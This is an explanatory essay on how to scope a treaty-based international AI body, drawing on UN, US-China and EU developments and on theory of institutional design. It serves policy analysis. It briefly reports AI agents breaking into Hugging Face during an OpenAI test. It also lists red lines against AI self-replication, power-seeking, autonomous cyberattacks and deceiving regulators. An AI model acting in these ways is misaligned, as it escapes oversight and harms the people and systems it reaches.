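# A narrow mandate for an international AI body: choosing and defining the issues it would govern

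## What an international AI body would do, and what exists at the end of 2026

An international AI body would be an organisation founded by treaty between states to deal with dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) that cross borders. Diplomats, researchers and the heads of some AI companies have proposed many versions since 2023. Some want a forum that publishes standards, while others want an inspectorate whose staff could enter the data centres where companies train and run AI systems. Many proposals would limit the body to a few dangers that no state can handle alone, such as AI-enabled weapons and AI systems that speed up the development of more powerful AI. They would leave other issues, such as privacy, copyright and employment, to national governments. No government has yet agreed to create a body with authority over developers of advanced AI.

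The mandate is the part of the founding treaty that states what the body is for and what it may do. It matters a lot because an international organisation has, roughly speaking, only the authority its members give it, and a government that dislikes a decision will usually begin by arguing that the decision was outside the mandate.

### Scope and powers

A mandate sets the body's scope and its powers. Scope is the range of subjects the body deals with. Powers are the actions it may take on those subjects, such as publishing advice, setting standards, inspecting, licensing and prohibiting.

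The 193 members of the United Nations General Assembly may discuss almost any question, from fisheries to war. The Assembly has little power over those questions, because its resolutions addressed to states are recommendations, and a state that ignores one breaks no law. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has nearly the same membership but deals only with chemical weapons, and has no say over nuclear weapons or pesticide residues in food. Its inspectors visit chemical plants and watch members destroy their stockpiles. At one member's request, they can also inspect a site in another member's territory at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse.

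A body with a narrow mandate can still have strong powers. Two draft treaties could both cover "AI models that help people make biological weapons", but one might let the body write an annual report while the other let it stop a company from training a model. When a government announces that it opposes global AI governance, a drafter needs to find out whether it objects to the subjects covered, the powers granted, or the existence of any institution at all.

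### Some technical terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many different tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting contracts. Because more capable systems keep being released, a treaty that uses the term "frontier AI" without a way to measure it will cover a different set of systems every few months.

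Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need about 317 years to do that much work, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about twelve days. A threshold is a figure, like 10^25 here, at which a rule begins to apply. Drafters like to use compute for thresholds because a company can estimate it before the model exists, though it is only a proxy for what the model can do.

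In automated AI research, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. If each generation does this work better than the one before, improvements can compound, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. A model that finds software flaws can help the owner fix them or an intruder exploit them, and the same knowledge of biology can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. Most of what a narrow mandate would cover is dual-use, so banning the technology outright is rarely an option.

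### The machinery that already exists

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies by resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence once a year, without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting of governments, companies and others, which the resolution scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies have a wide remit, which excludes military AI, but hardly any power.

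The panel can still issue warnings. In September 2026 its members warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). They were responding to an attack that summer on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the site during a test run by OpenAI.

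National institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Japan and the United States, do the actual testing of models. They check, often before release, whether new models can help with cyberattacks or weapons and whether the models escape their operators' control. They mostly depend on companies to hand the models over voluntarily. Countries cooperate largely by comparing methods. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which followed a meeting of ministers on 12 November, commits the two governments to "explore" sharing best practice on testing and exchanging knowledge of what advanced systems can do.

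The European Union comes closest to an international authority with enforcement powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But the Act is the law of a 27-member market, and companies are subject to it because they want to sell there. No worldwide organisation has the right to enter a data centre, examine a model or require a company's test results.

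### The call of 21 September

The nearest that a group of governments has come to asking for such an organisation is a one-page statement that Finland and Norway launched during the UN's annual gathering of leaders in New York. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
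- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see to it that countries in all regions can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification (the gathering of evidence that parties are keeping to an agreement), and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

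The third request uses the verb "explore", so a signatory has not promised to found an institution or to join one. Stubb, in his own words, went a little further in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish-language press release, where he urged UN members to take action so that international bodies with these abilities would exist. The listed powers are also modest, since setting standards, enabling verification and calling a meeting all fall short of licensing or prohibition, and "enable" leaves open whether the institution's own inspectors would do the verifying. The text defines its scope by a class of technology, frontier models, and does not list dangers, so a drafter who started from it would still have nearly all of the choosing and defining to do.

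Twenty-two people signed at the launch. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister of Finland signing. Press reports of "22 countries" seem to have counted signatures. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Italy or Poland, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Politico. Stubb said in the same coverage that he would prefer a body within the UN modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would refuse because of the UN label. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped that the G7 and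 G20 groups of large economies would take up the subject because they are smaller and more focused forums. The text does not call for a pause or a slowdown.

Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong : AI incident reporting is one way*. Added to the published list, they bring the total to 29. At the end of October the American and Chinese leaders had still not signed. By then Stubb and Støre had hosted a virtual meeting on what to do next. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, came away from it with the idea of a small, practical pilot scheme in which interested countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, much as airlines do.

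### The argument at the Security Council

Two days after the launch, on 23 September, company heads and scientists joined ministers in speaking at a high-level UN Security Council meeting on AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something close to a narrow mandate. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as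 the threats that need cooperation. Concentration of power would be much harder to fit into a narrow treaty than the other two.

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the American answer. He told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" and that no "global regulator" would secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not drift towards governance. News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports that he proposed regulation country by country instead, with each legislature acting for its own people.

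When Kratsios rejected control of "superintelligence", he was rejecting control of AI in general. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that the US government should call it superintelligence instead. Most writing about AI uses the word to mean a system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, which nobody has yet built. A treaty clause on "superintelligence" would be ambiguous between these two senses.

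China's ambassador, Fu Cong, had a different complaint. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he attacked major powers for trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, and called for open-source development and for AI to be a shared asset of humanity. Since 2025, Beijing has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, whose main themes are cooperation and access to the technology. China is friendlier than the United States to global institutions, at least in its speeches. Allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be a further step, which Fu did not offer.

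### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for any such body, have meanwhile been talking directly. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no matching statement. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue by November and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and each published its own account, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes. Trump told reporters as the visit ended that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open its technology up to a rival it was leading.

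The channel's purpose remains vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November public statements still did not reveal who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practice on testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be useful and would not require a new institution.

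Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. In the Chinese account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi used looser language, urging both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to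 Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. A drafter can therefore cite the 2024 text as common ground, but the Shenzhen understanding rests for now on Bessent's interview and some remarks by Trump.

Those remarks seem to conflict. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA). They may be consistent if his administration would accept a rule on a particular subject that it could settle with Beijing, but would refuse an organisation that stands above both countries. If so, cutting the list of subjects would not by itself win American consent. The evidence is thin, though, and Trump may not have a settled view.

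### Paris, and the meetings to come

Voluntary commitments have continued to multiply. On 9 November the French president's office announced a "Paris call for AI safety and security". Companies that signed it agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as an endorser. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not join. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted.

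Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The United Kingdom then takes over the G20 for 2027, and Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband has promised to make AI central to its agenda and to seek a single set of global standards. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports both this plan and the American objection to it. In June 2027 Geneva is due to host the next of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The earlier summits produced declarations and company pledges, none of them binding on a state.

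## The case for a narrow mandate, and the case against

Supporters of a narrow mandate make four claims, usually together. States that disagree about speech, privacy and markets can still agree to avoid a catastrophe. Governments will accept strong international powers only over a few subjects. A focused organisation is easier to staff and to judge. A limited organisation concentrates less power. It helps to consider these claims separately, because they fail in different ways and a drafter can accept some and reject others.

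### Two proposals

The best-known early proposal for a narrow mandate came from OpenAI, a company that the new body would regulate. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by three of OpenAI's founders, proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or compute, and it could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they meet safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deploy them. The founders wanted it to focus on "reducing existential risk and not issues that should be left to individual countries". Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The founders' example of an issue to leave to countries was what an AI should be allowed to say.

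The founders limited the authority to certain dangers and also to models above a threshold, so companies and open-source projects could build models below it without licences or audits. A model well below the threshold might still help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but the authority could not regulate it.

Judit Bayer's 2025 paper, *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, works out a similar idea in more detail. Bayer wants the European Union to start an organisation whose only task would be to prevent catastrophes, whether from highly autonomous AI or from people misusing frontier systems. She leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because, although she considers them important, she sees no prospect of global agreement on them. States, companies, researchers and civil society groups would all be members and would sign up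 to a few culturally neutral principles. Regions could adopt stricter rules among themselves. Her expectation that the organisation might later add working groups on ethics, human rights or data will not reassure governments worried about mission creep.

Bayer doubts that treaty law can enforce much in a fast-moving field, so she focuses on how customers reach powerful models. Most do so through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. The organisation she proposes would keep a register of licensed APIs for high-risk models and remove those that broke the principles. She concedes that developers could get round the register with unregistered or cloned APIs, or by running a model in a closed system. Closed systems are a serious gap for a narrow mandate, because a company that uses AI to build its next AI does so on its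 own machines, with no outside customer, and so needs no licensed API.

### Can states that disagree agree on catastrophe?

The United States has mostly left the internet to companies, the European Union regulates it to protect rights such as privacy, and China censors and monitors it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, predicts the same split over AI. China's 2023 measures on generative AI bar chatbots from producing content related to the "subversion of state power". It is hard to imagine the United States signing a treaty that included this rule, or China signing one that forbade it. But an engineered pandemic would kill people in all three places, so their governments have reason to prevent one whatever their views on free speech.

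But governments can share a fear without agreeing on a rule. Ryan Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, points out that nuclear dangers were much easier to define than those of AI. The Chinese, Russian and American governments disagree about a lot, but broadly accept that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad for them. Experts still dispute what the long-term dangers of AI are, so an organisation would struggle to rank them, let alone act on them. Since Nabil wrote, around the end of 2023, incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face have given governments something more concrete to discuss, but have not settled how to define the dangers.

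Nabil also gives an example of how a narrow subject can still divide countries. In autumn 2023 UN members voted on their first resolution on autonomous weapons, which did little more than stress the need to understand and address the problem. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight, including China, Israel and Türkiye, abstained. He concludes that the UN would do better to begin with non-military uses of AI, where major powers are less divided. A mandate built around weapons and catastrophe would begin where they are more divided.

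In contrast to that vote, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. It covers far more subjects, and China and Russia accepted it even though it opposes using AI for mass surveillance. But the recommendation is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. So agreement seems to depend at least as much on what each state would have to give up as on how many subjects a rule covers. Autonomous weapons are a narrow subject, but armies want them. A rule on self-improving AI would also require the leading states to give up something, perhaps their lead, and they might still refuse even though they all want to avoid catastrophe.

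The claim about agreement is also weaker for states that have no frontier laboratories. They would take on obligations, pay dues and perhaps accept inspections. In return they would get protection from a global disaster, but they would get most of that protection anyway if the leading states restrained themselves. Many of these governments are more interested in what AI could do for their schools, hospitals and farms. The Carnegie Endowment found that potential benefits had received less attention than dangers in proposals for international governance, and suggested that the weak representation of poorer countries might be the reason.

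A company could move a prohibited project to a country outside the treaty, so drafters need to give states a reason to join even if those states are not building the AI systems that cause concern. The obvious way is to add a subject those states care about.

### When adding a subject helps

Political scientists call this issue linkage: joining separate subjects in one bargain so that a state that loses on one can gain on another. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, set out three conjectures about when states will widen an agreement's scope:

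- Scope grows when the parties are more numerous and more different from one another. If one government cares more about subject X and another about subject Y, each can give way on the subject it cares less about.
- Scope grows when the benefits of an agreement go mainly to some states and the costs fall mainly on others. A second subject can compensate the losers.
- Scope grows when states have strong incentives to cheat. A state tempted to break one rule may hold back if it would lose something valuable under another.

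They also list the drawbacks of adding subjects. Each one takes more negotiating, gives some party another chance to delay the deal to get better terms, and raises the risk that a failure on one subject causes the others to fail too. They expect states to add subjects until the drawbacks of the next one would roughly equal its benefits.

The evidence for these conjectures is thin. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) compared eight case studies by colleagues on the project, none of which had tested the conjecture about numerous and different parties. One environmental study strongly supported the other two conjectures, but a study of aviation agreements found qualified evidence against the one about uneven costs and benefits. The environmental study covered problems in which some states pollute and others suffer. The polluters refuse to join an agreement that relies on sanctions,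 because the sanctions would fall on them, so the states that suffer may have to pay them to stop. The analogy is awkward for AI because the "polluters" would be the rich states with frontier laboratories, and few people would ask Kenya to pay the United States for restraint. A workable package for AI has to give both these states and the states exposed to harm a reason to sign.

In an invented example, states A and B have frontier laboratories and state C has none. The three are considering a rule on AI that improves AI, a set of rules on what AI systems may say, and a promise to share access to AI's benefits. Each state assigns each subject a value relative to staying outside the treaty, and joins only if its total is above zero. C values the self-improvement rule at −1 because signing brings burdens, and C gets most of the extra safety whether it signs or not. B strongly objects to the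 content rules. Sharing access is a small loss for A and B and a large gain for C.

| Subjects in the treaty | A | B | C | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement rule | +3 | +2 | −1 | A and B |
| Content rules | +2 | −4 | +1 | A and C |
| Shared access | −1 | −1 | +3 | C |
| Self-improvement rule, content rules | +5 | −2 | 0 | A |
| Self-improvement rule, shared access | +2 | +1 | +2 | A, B and C |
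| Content rules, shared access | +1 | −5 | +4 | A and C |
| All three | +4 | −3 | +3 | A and C |

C won't sign a treaty that contains only the self-improvement rule. If content rules are added, B won't sign either, and C still has no reason to because its net gain is exactly zero. With all three subjects, C joins but B does not, which leaves one of the two states with frontier laboratories unregulated. All the states sign only when the treaty combines the self-improvement rule with shared access. A treaty on two subjects can therefore work better than one that covers all three or only one. A drafter who limits the treaty to a single subject on principle may lose a state that would have joined if a second were added.

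The numbers are made up, and the result depends on them. A and B each get one point less from the winning package than from the self-improvement rule alone. They will accept that loss only if each would lose more than a point from C's absence, for instance because C has cheap electricity and would host data centres for companies avoiding the rule. If C could never host a serious project, A and B would do better with a treaty between the two of them.

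The bargain is also fragile. If B lost two points by sharing access instead of one, its total would fall to zero and it would stay out. C knows that the others want its signature, so it may ask for more, and B can concede very little more.

Shared access can also be a weaker inducement than it looks. The usual precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the offer worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to restrict supply, so a country that disliked the conditions had no other supplier. If one of today's AI powers gave C the shared AI technology without conditions, C would already have its three points, and joining would again be worth −1. The inducement works only if A and B agree on the conditions. They would also have to choose carefully what to share,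 since some of the systems that poorer countries want could help people do what the treaty is meant to prevent.

### Strong powers over few subjects

Governments are wary of foreign inspectors, and it seems reasonable that they would accept them for one or two grave dangers but not for AI in general. Writers who make this argument sometimes cite Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), who describe a "breadth vs. depth" dilemma in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* By depth they mean strict rules and ambitious commitments, and by breadth they mean how many states take part, not how many subjects a treaty covers. They argue that a central institution will probably have to restrict its membership to keep its rules strict, or weaken its rules to keep a wide membership.

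This argument supports a narrow mandate only if dropping subjects makes membership acceptable enough to states that a treaty can keep both its strict rules and its members. Cihon and colleagues offer partial support for this, suggesting that major powers might join a specific effort when a comprehensive package would put them off. One option they mention is to split military AI into separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them.

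In their main example, though, negotiators weakened an agreement's requirements instead of narrowing its subject. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected the US Senate to block a strict treaty. They settled for a system in which countries make pledges and review them, with few legal obligations, so that the president could join without the Senate. The United States later left anyway. A drafter who has cut the mandate down to one danger may still have to choose between strict requirements and a major power's participation, because regulating that danger could burden that power most.

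Trade is the main counterexample. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 left out several large parts of the economy. Its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), covers most trade, including agriculture and services, and has a stronger system for settling disputes. Koremenos and colleagues describe how the countries that produce most patents moved intellectual property into the WTO because it offered better enforcement than the existing specialised organisation. Scope and powers grew together, which fits the conjecture that states link subjects to discourage cheating, since a country that breaks a rule on wine can then lose sales of beef.

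It is unclear whether an AI body could follow the same path. Trading partners gain from one another's compliance every day and can retaliate in small, measured steps, and the WTO began with almost half a century of practice to draw on. A new AI organisation would have neither advantage. The claim that a body with strong powers needs a short list of subjects is therefore plausible as advice on where to begin, but weaker as a general rule about institutions. It also does not address the apparent American objection to any authority above the state.

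### Staffing the body and judging its work

The practical argument for a narrow mandate is that a general AI agency would have to cover several fields, and people who know one rarely know the others. Nabil takes three problems that such an agency would inherit: autonomous weapons, facial recognition in countries with poor human rights records, and the lack of AI capacity in developing economies. These belong to arms control, human rights and development. He warns against an "overly broad global AI agency without a specific mandate". But he would prefer existing UN agencies to take up AI within their fields, mostly through voluntary frameworks, so he only partly supports the case for a new organisation with a short list of tasks.

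A single specialised organisation would at least reduce the number of experts needed. Cihon and colleagues observed in 2020 that when many organisations work on AI, each has to find its own machine learning specialists, who are scarce and expensive. Competition from companies has not made them easier to hire since.

A narrow mandate gives the organisation a clear purpose, but judging its success is harder than supporters tend to assume. If it exists to prevent catastrophes, ten years without one could mean that it succeeded or that it was never needed. Member states would have to look at intermediate results, such as how many inspections it completed, how quickly it passed on reports of incidents, and whether it caught violations that others later confirmed. The founding treaty could name these measures.

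Under a narrow mandate, people would go on suffering harms that the organisation could not address. The proposals by OpenAI and Bayer leave out surveillance, discrimination by algorithms, disinformation and lost jobs. Supporters can answer that other laws can still govern the subjects a treaty omits. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) starts from the point that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that not every AI issue requires it. The supporters' answer works well for the European Union, which has the AI Act, but less well for a small country whose citizens use a foreign chatbot and whose regulator the company can ignore without much consequence.

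A narrow body can also worsen problems outside its mandate. From 1987 governments used the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and encouraged industry to replace them with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments later had to amend the protocol, in Kigali, to deal with this. Cihon and colleagues use the case to show what happens when no central authority manages the overlap between treaties. An AI body responsible only for preventing catastrophe might similarly ignore competition and privacy, and favour rules that keep powerful models in the hands of a few companies because a few are easier to monitor. A drafter can reduce this risk by requiring the body to assess the side effects of its rules and report them to its members, without giving it authority over those other subjects.

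### Who would hold the power

A narrow mandate limits the damage if companies or governments capture an international AI body, or if the body fails. A central institution gives them a single target for lobbying, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic as a warning. If the institution also handles many subjects, whoever captures it gains influence over all of them, and its failure affects them all. Spreading the work over many institutions does not reliably prevent capture, because powerful states and companies can afford to send people to every meeting and small states cannot.

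However, a body with a single subject can be powerful, as OpenAI's proposed authority would be. If a body limits compute to prevent one kind of catastrophe, it affects almost everything people do with AI, from drug research to translation. Cihon and colleagues make this point about rules on computing power and data generally. A mandate with a narrow purpose can have very wide effects, so a government that fears concentrated power should check the body's powers before relying on its narrow scope.

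Another objection concerns legitimacy, meaning whether people subject to the body would have good reason to accept its authority. Somebody has to decide which risks are extreme enough to count. The companies and states that own the technology know the most about it and will have a lot of influence over that decision, and they can draw the line so that their ordinary business falls outside it. In its 2023 post, OpenAI, which was already selling AI systems, judged the risks of those systems comparable to those of other internet technologies and reserved heavy regulation for future ones. A limit on training more powerful systems could also let today's leaders keep the systems they have while stopping latecomers from catching up. China's ambassador made a related complaint to the Security Council in September.

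None of this makes the line wrong. OpenAI was asking for inspections that would apply to itself. Its founders also said the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight, and admitted they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it.

Bayer sees a danger of capture. She thinks powerful states may dominate her organisation, leading companies may entrench themselves in it, and smaller countries and civil society may be shut out. In her design, companies would help to regulate APIs but could not define the categories of risk on their own. States could veto the founding standards but not their technical enforcement. She also proposes rotating seats, a right of appeal and public comment periods.

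These safeguards would help address who controls the body. They would do less for a government whose main grievance is that the body ignores the harms that government cares about most. The veto could make that grievance permanent, since a single state satisfied with the original standards could block any attempt to widen them. Such a government needs something else in the bargain, as C did, or another institution that addresses those harms.

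### One body, several, or only a treaty

A Carnegie Endowment paper expresses doubt that any single institution could govern AI. It predicts that a "regime complex" will develop instead, meaning a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks, none of which is in charge of the others. Climate policy works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, funds and groups of cities. The paper gives three reasons why this arrangement suits AI: different institutions can work on different problems at the same time, each can have the members that suit its subject (whether nearly every state or a handful with the relevant technology), and work can start without a treaty.

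The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is a good example of what such an institution can achieve. Although it is an informal arrangement, banks reduce their dealings with countries on its blacklist, and the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have accepted its standards.

The paper also acknowledges two drawbacks. Without coordination, institutions duplicate some work and leave other work undone. And a state that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found a rival. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has produced extreme fragmentation there.

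These arguments are much stronger against a general AI agency than against a narrow one. A body with two or three subjects would join the UN panel, the national testing institutes and the European Commission in the regime complex, and would rely on them for the issues it left out. Its supporters would find it harder to show that even those two or three subjects need an organisation.

All four claims could be true and the right answer might still be a treaty with no secretariat, because a treaty does not have to create a body. Koremenos and colleagues note that most bilateral treaties have no formal organisation. The claims about agreement and strong powers support a narrow treaty just as well as a narrow body, because both are about what states will sign. The claims about staffing and concentrated power apply only if there is a body, and they are reasons only to limit it.

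The case for an organisation has to rest on other grounds. Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that states will centralise tasks when they cannot see what others are doing, when they are uncertain about the facts, when there are many parties, and when the temptation to cheat is strong. The eight case studies supported these conjectures much better than the ones about scope. For frontier AI, three of the four conditions seem to hold. Companies train models inside data centres that outsiders cannot see into, nobody is sure what the next models will be able to do, and a state that secretly broke a rule on self-improving AI might gain a great deal. The exception is the number of parties, since only a few states have frontier laboratories. If only those states made the agreement, they could perhaps check on one another directly.

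Centralising a task can be modest in scope, such as collecting information. Under the 1998 OECD convention against bribing foreign officials, each country passes its own law and tries offenders in its own courts, while central inspections check that governments police their companies. WTO panels decide who has broken the rules and leave retaliation to the injured country. An AI treaty could borrow either arrangement. National institutes would keep testing models, and a small secretariat would check their methods and share the institutes' findings with all parties.

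Speed is another reason to start small. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues, who give these figures, think a well-designed institution covering a coherent set of issues could do a lot of good, but they worry more about a badly designed one, which would be hard to replace and might discredit later attempts.

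A drafter would therefore do well to write the rule before designing the organisation, and then ask what the parties need to know about one another but cannot find out for themselves. Under a ban on helping terrorists to make biological weapons with AI, they may need to know fairly little, since every government already wants to catch such people and can use its own criminal law. The case for a common inspectorate is much stronger with a limit on AI systems that improve AI, because each leading state would want to see inside its rival's data centres but would hate to let the rival's officials into its own.

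## Choosing which issues to govern centrally

Biological terrorism and self-improving AI are equally grave dangers, but they differ in how much they need an international body. Drafters choosing issues therefore have to consider more than how much harm each could do. Six tests are useful: severity, borders, competition, shared interest, definition, and gaps in what existing bodies do.

### Six tests

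An issue passes the severity test if it could cause a catastrophe that people could not easily undo. An engineered pandemic is the standard example, because nobody can recall a virus once it has begun to spread. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to a briefing for US officials in 2023. They held ingredients that could start a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. His demonstration was a good reason to take the danger seriously, although it did not show that a novice could have done the laboratory work.

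An issue passes the border test if the least careful state sets the risk for everyone. If one country lets a company publish a model that writes attack software, people elsewhere can download the model and run it, even if their own laws forbid it. An issue does not pass merely because many countries face it. Biased hiring software is common, but a government can protect its own job applicants by banning it at home.

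The competition test is whether a state that acted alone would lose out to its rivals. An army that requires a person to approve each strike may react more slowly than an enemy that does not, so its generals will resist the requirement unless the enemy accepts it too. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) see the same problem in AI generally. They argue that Washington and Beijing both recognise the risks, but that each worries restraint would give the other an advantage.

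The leading powers share an interest if each would rather have a rule that binds everyone, itself included, than no rule. The clearest example is the 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. On most AI issues, these two countries' interests matter most because they hold roughly 75 and 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, respectively, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

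A treaty is most useful when states both compete and share an interest, so that each would like to be the only one without limits but would still prefer limits on everyone to limits on no one. If states face no competition, each can act alone and a treaty adds little, and if they share no interest, they will not sign.

An issue passes the definition test only if drafters can define it and inspectors can check it. Manipulation by AI is a hard case. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a closed session in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed what AI should never be allowed to do. They found it difficult to say what counts as "material" manipulation and to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm.

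Finally, a new body should take on work that no other body already does well. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs chemists and inspectors, and in March 2026 it reported on ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, suggests building on the OPCW's work.

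### The lists that others have drawn

In March 2024 a group of leading AI scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, increase its own power unduly, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its designers and regulators about any of these. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic when the scientists presented the proposal to them, though this did not commit the officials to anything.

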